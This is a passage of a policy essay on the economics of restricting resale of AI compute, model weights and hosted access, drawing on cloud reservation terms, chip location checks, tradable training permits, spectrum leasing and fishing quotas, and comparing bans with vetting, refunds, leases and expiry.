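A customer can't resell a reservation of computing capacity bought with a volume discount. Each account may sell at most 5,000 reservations over its lifetime, worth at most $50,000 in total. A company that overestimated its needs can therefore recover some money, but the limits are too low for anyone to make a living as a dealer.

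The ban on selling discounted reservations protects Amazon's price discrimination. Suppose a reservation normally costs $40,000, and a large customer pays $32,000. Without the ban, he could resell it for $38,000, pay Amazon's 12% fee of $4,560, and make $1,440. A customer with a 5% discount would lose money even without the ban, because he would have paid $38,000 and would receive only $35,200 after the fee if he resold at the full $40,000. Resale for profit therefore requires a discount of more than 12%, and Amazon most needs to restrain the customers with discounts that large.

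According to Spot's *Adapting to change*, this ban had been in Amazon's terms since at least 2014, but Amazon rarely enforced it. In late 2023 Amazon told customers that this would change on 15 January 2024. Ben-Nahum (2024) quotes the notice, which told recipients that they might have listed or sold discounted reservations and that Amazon might block all such sales from that date. Customers had apparently been making forbidden sales on Amazon's own marketplace. Amazon could therefore enforce the ban without suing anyone, by refusing to process the sales.

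Amazon has since extended its resale restrictions to On-Demand Capacity Reservations, which hold servers for a customer at the ordinary hourly price without a long commitment. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that Amazon's terms have expressly prohibited resale of these reservations since July 2026. Amazon may cancel the purchase or shut down running servers if it merely suspects resale. This makes enforcement much quicker, but a customer with an innocent explanation could lose a week's work before Amazon considers it.

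Price discrimination is a less likely motive here, since many of these customers pay the normal price. Amazon may be more worried about hoarding. When chips are scarce, a speculator could reserve capacity he doesn't need and sell it to someone who arrived too late, as ticket scalpers do. Amazon also forbids customers to request Capacity Blocks, which reserve AI chips for a fixed period, through a third party, a practice the terms call "proxy purchasing", according to ConductAtlas. Fennell's screening should work better here than with free model weights, because speculators must pay for the hours whether or not they find a buyer.

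A customer who can't sell spare hours might instead use them to mine cryptocurrency, which needs only computing power and produces something he can sell to anyone. Amazon's service terms forbid that as well.

### Time on a public supercomputer

Operators of public research computers generally give time away, so they have even more reason to prevent resale. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility in Tennessee, which houses the Frontier supercomputer, allows researchers to use its machines only for work within their approved project and forbids them to share passwords. A research group with unused time cannot lawfully let an outsider log in, or run an unrelated job on the outsider's behalf, so the limit on use has most of the effect of a ban on transfer.

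The facility can enforce the part about logins fairly well because it checks each user's identity and charges every job to a project. It is harder to notice that a job belongs to somebody else's research, particularly if the outsider works in the same field. A laboratory also has good reasons to obey, since it will want to apply for time again and the referees are often people it knows.

### Checking where a chip is

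An exporter can send an inspector to check whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country, but an inspector can visit only so many buildings. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne proposed a cheaper method based on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay.

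Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Hong Kong is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Delaying the response makes a chip appear further away. To make it appear closer, a smuggler would have to extract its secret key and put the key in a device near the server.

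A slow response proves much less than a quick one, because the chip may have moved or the network may be congested. A chip that doesn't respond may have been smuggled or may be broken. The check is therefore most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. If 99,000 of 100,000 exported chips respond promptly, inspectors can concentrate on the other 1,000.

Requiring chips to report their location would raise the chance of detecting diversion, but it would do nothing about rental. If a Chinese company logs in to a chip in Malaysia, the chip will correctly report that it is in Malaysia. The check also can't detect a change of owner within the same city, or distinguish a lawful tenant from a subtenant who has replaced them.

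The technology for locating chips is further along than the law. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install, though smugglers presumably would not. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, proposed to make location checks compulsory for exported advanced chips. Morrison Foerster does not list such checks among the main changes in the November 2026 rule, which relies instead on companies to investigate their own customers.

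## What is lost when resale is forbidden, and partial restrictions

A ban on resale causes losses even when everyone obeys it. Alchian described exchange as a way for a buyer to compete with other people who want the same thing. Without resale, capacity stays with whoever obtained it first unless the issuer reassigns it. The loss is much larger for chip time, which only one customer can use, than for model weights, which the developer can license to any number of people.

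### Chip time in the wrong hands

Suppose a biology company has reserved 1,000 chip-hours worth $2 each to it, and a weather forecaster would get $5 of value from each. A sale at any price in between would make both better off, for a total gain of $3,000. If the terms forbid the sale, the biology company uses the hours for its own less valuable work, and that gain is lost. The loss is smaller if the forecaster can rent new hours elsewhere. If these cost $4 each to supply, the ban wastes $2,000, because the new hours cost $4,000 and the only additional work done is the biology company's, which is worth $2,000.

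A holder who can't sell also gains little by economising. Suppose a programmer could rewrite the biology company's software for $600 so that it needed only 600 hours. If the company could sell the other 400 hours at $4 each, it would gain $1,000 after paying the programmer. Under a ban, it would spend $600 to free hours it has no use for. Alchian's theorem on cost bearing predicts this kind of waste among public owners, but a private company that can't sell what it saves has the same weak incentive to economise.

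Banning the resale of compute obscures prices less than banning the sale of shares in Alchian's auditorium. Nobody knows what those shares are worth, but cloud companies quote prices for new chip time every day. The compute ban does hide the price at which existing customers would give up their hours, so a cloud company whose chips are all reserved can't easily tell whether it needs another data centre or has customers who are hoarding time.

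Silvia Console Battilana, a co-founder of the auction-design firm Auctionomics, argues in Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) that easier trading and futures markets would expand investment and competition. Her firm designs markets, so she has a stake in the question, but exchanges evidently see demand too. Gupta, in *AI compute has a governance problem*, counts three regulated exchanges that have announced compute futures, including CME Group on 12 May 2026. A futures contract can pay out in cash based on a published rental price, so customers can trade one without handing over their chip time.

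Most of these losses disappear with model weights, because the developer can license a hospital at almost no extra cost without a bank having to give up its copy. A ban on resale can still keep some buyers out. If the developer charges $100,000 and the hospital would pay only $40,000, the ban stops the hospital from buying the licence of a bank that has finished with it and might accept $30,000. But the developer could offer the hospital a lower price, and if it refuses, the underlying problem is the developer's pricing.

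Two other losses are harder to avoid. If the bank spent $500,000 adapting the model to read contracts, the developer can license the original to a second bank but can't supply the first bank's adaptation. And if the developer goes out of business, there may be nobody left to issue new licences.

Forbidding the resale of hosted access usually wastes little, because when a customer leaves quota unused, the provider can run other customers' requests on the same chips. The customer has still paid for something he didn't use. A ban on resale wastes capacity mainly when the provider sets chips aside for one customer while turning others away.

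### Permits that developers could trade

In February 2026 the World Economic Forum published a proposal to make permission to train large models tradable. Joel Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, takes his model from the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. Regulators there issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. His version for AI would work like this:

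1. A regulator defines which training runs are high-stakes, using the amount of compute and signs of what the model can do.
2. The regulator caps the total compute for those runs in a given period and sells permits for that amount.
3. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards. Their findings set a risk multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs.
4. Developers buy and sell permits among themselves.
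5. The regulator audits developers at random and imposes escalating penalties.

A permit would not include chips. Suppose each permit covers 10^24 operations and costs $1 million. A run of 10^26 operations would normally need 100 permits. A developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would pay $80 million, and one with a multiplier of 1.5 would pay $150 million, so the second could save $70 million by matching the first one's safeguards. If the safer developer sold a permit to the riskier one, it would cover only about half as much computing.

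Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a rival scheme that covers only the running of finished models, because they fear that a cap on training would hold back research. Companies would receive free allowances, which they could sell or save for later years. In their model, a company that uses x units of computing has utility −x^(−k) − ax, where a is the cost of each unit and k describes how quickly performance improves with more computing. Without trading, the best amount of computing is (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If an allowance for one unit sells for b, the best amount falls to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

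For example, with k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, the company cuts its computing from 10 units to 5, even if it has plenty of allowances, because it can't sell the ones it uses. A ban on resale removes this incentive to economise. However, the model treats a company's allowances as fixed, while the proposed allocation rule gives more to companies that compute more. That would weaken the incentive and leave no firm cap on the total.

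Christoph acknowledges that a regulator would struggle to decide which runs count, to stop developers from splitting a large run into smaller ones, and to keep audits from becoming government surveillance. The audits also need technology for checking developers' claims. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size of a developer's training and inference resources among the claims a verification system might cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers instead of particular models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which would give developers less reason to split their runs.

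A more basic weakness of the comparison with carbon is that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while the same amount of computing can train a weather model or a hacking tool. A market gives permits to whoever will pay most, so its safety depends on how well the multipliers measure risk. A rich developer might also buy more permits than it needs in order to keep them from a rival. Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to move abroad if they have to buy their permits. They also recognise the objection that any such limit could slow growth and weaken national security.

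Tradable permits limit the total amount of computing for certain purposes, while a ban on resale is meant to control who does it. A government could combine them by letting only approved developers trade permits.

### What happened with radio licences

American radio regulators have tried both strict control and trading. From 1927 to 1981, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and its predecessor awarded licences through hearings on the merits of competing applicants. They also specified the service, technology and business model for each licence, according to the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023). A company with a better use for a frequency had to ask the regulator, usually over the objections of existing operators, rather than simply buy it.

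In 1959 Ronald Coase asked why prices couldn't determine whether a frequency should go to the police, a taxi company or a film studio. He compared spectrum to land. If one person could plant a crop, a second could build a house on it and a third could knock the house down for a car park, the result would be chaos, but only because there were no property rights. Coase wanted regulators to aim for the most valuable use of the spectrum, and to manage interference with that aim in mind instead of always minimising it.

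The FCC switched to lotteries for assigning spectrum licences in 1981 and began auctioning them in 1994. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, estimate by a rule of thumb that competitive bidding averted about $17 billion in losses to the American economy. That figure supports auctioning the initial licences, but it is much weaker evidence for the value of letting the winners resell them.

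Leasing came later. Under a test from 1963, a licensee had to keep close control of the transmitters themselves, including daily operations and staff. This made it hard to rent out unused spectrum to a company that wanted to build its own network. In May 2003 the FCC adopted a looser test, set out in FCC's *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers* (2003), and created two kinds of lease:

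| | Licensee keeps control | Licensee hands over control for the term |
|---|---|---|
| What the FCC requires | Notice of the lease | Approval, by a faster procedure |
| Who is mainly responsible for breaches | The licensee | The company leasing the spectrum |
| What the licensee must be able to do | Oversee and inspect operations, and end the lease | Less, since the duties pass to the other company |

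Commissioner Michael Copps dissented but still hoped that trading could bring fallow rural spectrum into use (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*). In *Enabling efficient wireless communications*, Mayo and Wallsten (2010) later examined every licence transaction since 1994. They found that a large amount of spectrum was changing hands each year, and that the FCC had cut approval times so sharply that approval had become more like notification. They caution that this doesn't prove the market works efficiently.

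A cloud company could copy the first kind of lease by letting a tenant sublet chips on condition that the tenant remains responsible and can cut the subtenant off. But breaches are easier to notice in radio, because a badly run transmitter disrupts its neighbours, who have good reason to complain. Victims of fraud may never learn which chips the fraudster used.

Selling in small pieces also caused a problem in spectrum auctions. A phone company could win some of the licences it needed for a network but miss an essential one. Similarly, a developer that needs 1,000 connected chips for a month gains little from 1,000 separate sellers with one chip each. A resale market for training capacity would have to trade in large blocks or let buyers bid for a whole package.

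### Fishermen who had to fish their own quota

Fishing quotas show how holders can comply with a restriction and still defeat its purpose. In 1995 the US National Marine Fisheries Service introduced individual quotas for halibut and sablefish off Alaska, each giving its holder a percentage of the permitted catch. The regulators wanted working fishermen, not distant investors, to own the quotas. Owners may sell, but an individual newcomer who wants to buy must have worked 150 days in an American fishing crew, according to the agency's *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska* (2014). The owner must also be on board when the boat catches his fish.

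Most people who received quota at the start were exempt from the second rule. They could stay ashore and hire a skipper, as long as they owned the boat. The regulators set no minimum ownership share until 1999, when they required 20%. Some holders then acquired a stake in the skipper's boat for a single trip. In 2014 the regulators responded by requiring holders to have owned their stake for twelve months.

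According to Fishermen's News, Frank Miles of Kodiak, who proposed a separate limit on hired skippers in 2009, said that abuse of the 20% rule was widespread and that the exemption encouraged leasing. Individual owners had no exemption in Southeast Alaska. Elsewhere, hired skippers' share of the halibut landed for the original individual holders rose from 9% in 1995 to 54% in 2011, according to Fisheries Service data. Their share of the sablefish rose from 7% to 73%.

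Not all of these arrangements were disguised leases. Some ageing owners kept their boats and promoted a crew member, and some hired skippers told regulators that the work let them earn a living while saving for their own quota. Later buyers, who never had the exemption, also found a way around the rule. InvestigateWest's *As Alaska's deadliest catches become more regulated* describes "walk-ons", who board the boat and leave the fishing to others.

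A cloud company that requires customers to use their own chip time should expect similar arrangements. A laboratory that runs an outsider's job under its own name is much like a quota holder who buys into a boat for one trip. The consequences might also be worse, because leasing quota doesn't raise the total permitted catch, while lending chips to a criminal can do great harm even if total chip time stays the same. The Alaskan figures measure the use of an exemption, so they are weaker evidence against a rule that exempts nobody.

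### When vetting beats a ban

The biology company's sale to the forecaster would produce a gain of $3,000. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a buyer will use the hours to do H dollars of harm to other people. On average, a free sale is then worth $3,000 − 0.01H. A ban that prevents the sale produces neither the gain nor the harm, so it is better than free sale only if H exceeds $300,000.

The cloud company may do better by vetting the buyer first. If vetting costs $500 and cuts the chance of harm to 0.1%, a vetted sale is worth $2,500 − 0.001H. Vetting is better than free sale if H is above about $55,600 and better than a ban if H is below $2.5 million.

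| Harm if the buyer is dangerous (H) | Free sale | Vetted sale | Ban | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2,800 | $2,480 | $0 | Free sale |
| $200,000 | $1,000 | $2,300 | $0 | Vetted sale |
| $1 million | −$7,000 | $1,500 | $0 | Vetted sale |
| $5 million | −$47,000 | −$2,500 | $0 | Ban |

Vetting is best over a wide range, but this result depends on invented numbers. If the sale were for only 100 hours, the gain would be $300, less than the $500 cost of the check. A buyer who makes ten purchases needs only one full check, so vetting suits regular customers better than people who want a few hours once. Vetting also turns away some honest buyers. If it rejects one in ten, the lost gain averages about $300 per attempted sale, and vetting beats free sale only when H is above about $88,900.

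The calculation also overstates the case for a ban, because it assumes that a ban stops every sale. If it stops all the honest buyers but half of the dangerous ones still find a seller, the ban is better than free sale only if H exceeds $600,000. On the other hand, if the possible harm is enormous, no realistic check is good enough. If H is $10 billion, a sale is worth allowing only if the chance of harm after vetting is below one in four million. A thousand chip-hours would rarely enable anyone to do that much harm, but the weights of a very dangerous model might.

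The gain from reselling weights is small. If a customer saves only $100 by buying from a licensee instead of licensing from the developer, an effective ban is better than free sale whenever H is above $10,000. A ban is therefore easier to justify for weights than for compute, although it is much harder to enforce.

### Four partial restrictions

Fennell objects to treating alienability as all-or-nothing. An issuer can restrict who may buy, when, or at what price, and can combine these limits in ways that keep some of the benefits of resale.

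One option is to allow sale only to approved buyers, as Alaska does by requiring crew experience. The issuer can publish its conditions in advance or decide case by case. Publishing them makes it harder for the issuer to reject a buyer merely to protect its own prices, but it lets a dangerous buyer learn which documents to forge. A deadline for the decision also matters, because chip time loses value while the parties wait.

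The issuer can instead ban resale and offer a refund for anything the holder returns. Fennell calls this a put option, since the holder decides whether to sell but doesn't choose the buyer or the price. If the biology company paid $3 an hour for time now worth $2 an hour to it, it will accept a refund of $2.50 an hour but not $1.50. The cloud company can then sell the returned hours to the forecaster after its usual checks. Bornstein and Bedi give the example of Michigan's bottle deposits, which brought back 95% of bottles after a year.

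Fennell warns that people may acquire something only to collect the refund, and suggests capping the refund at the original cost. That works for paid chip time. For free time on a public supercomputer, any cash refund would attract applicants who wanted the cash, so credit towards a later project would be safer. A fixed refund also exposes the cloud company to falling prices. If rents dropped to $1.50, customers could still return every unused hour for $2.50, so the refund should probably follow the current rent.

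Short leases with consent resemble the FCC's arrangement. A tenant might sublet 500 chips for two weeks to a named company, which would get its own login. The cloud company would then know who was using the chips and could shut off that login without disturbing the tenant. A complete ban gives the tenant a reason to share his password instead, and the cloud company would then know less about who was using the chips.

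Expiry is the simplest restriction to administer, but expired capacity reaches a better user only if the issuer reassigns it. Expiry can also encourage holders to run trivial work just before the deadline, as with the university laboratory's leftover hours. A public agency could reduce this waste by reclaiming part of an unused grant every three months, while other researchers still have time to use it.

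| Restriction | Chip time | Hosted access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to approved buyers | Suits large blocks, where the gain covers the cost of vetting | Suits large contracts; otherwise the provider can open a new account | Seller may keep a copy |
| Return for a refund | Suits unused hours, if the issuer has time to resell them | Suits prepaid credit | Issuer gains nothing it lacked, and the holder may keep a copy |
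| Short lease with consent | Suits it well, with a separate login | Suits named resellers | Works only if the weights stay on a sealed machine |
| Expiry | Suits grants and reservations | Suits keys and unused credit | Ends permission but leaves the file, unless a sealed machine needs a new key |

For chip time, a refund is probably the best default, with vetted sales or subleases for large blocks. Small customers would not have to find and check a buyer, and the cloud company would deal directly with whoever used the hours next. A provider of hosted access could similarly refund unused credit. It can also authorise named resellers, as Anthropic already does.

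For weights, the developer can license each new user directly, and vet them if the model is dangerous enough to justify it. To avoid wasting the bank's $500,000 adaptation, the developer could let the bank sell its changes to anyone already licensed to use the original model. This is practical when the bank has stored its changes in a small add-on file that doesn't work without the original. If the bank has altered the whole set of weights, the developer would have to let it send the complete modified file to other licensees.
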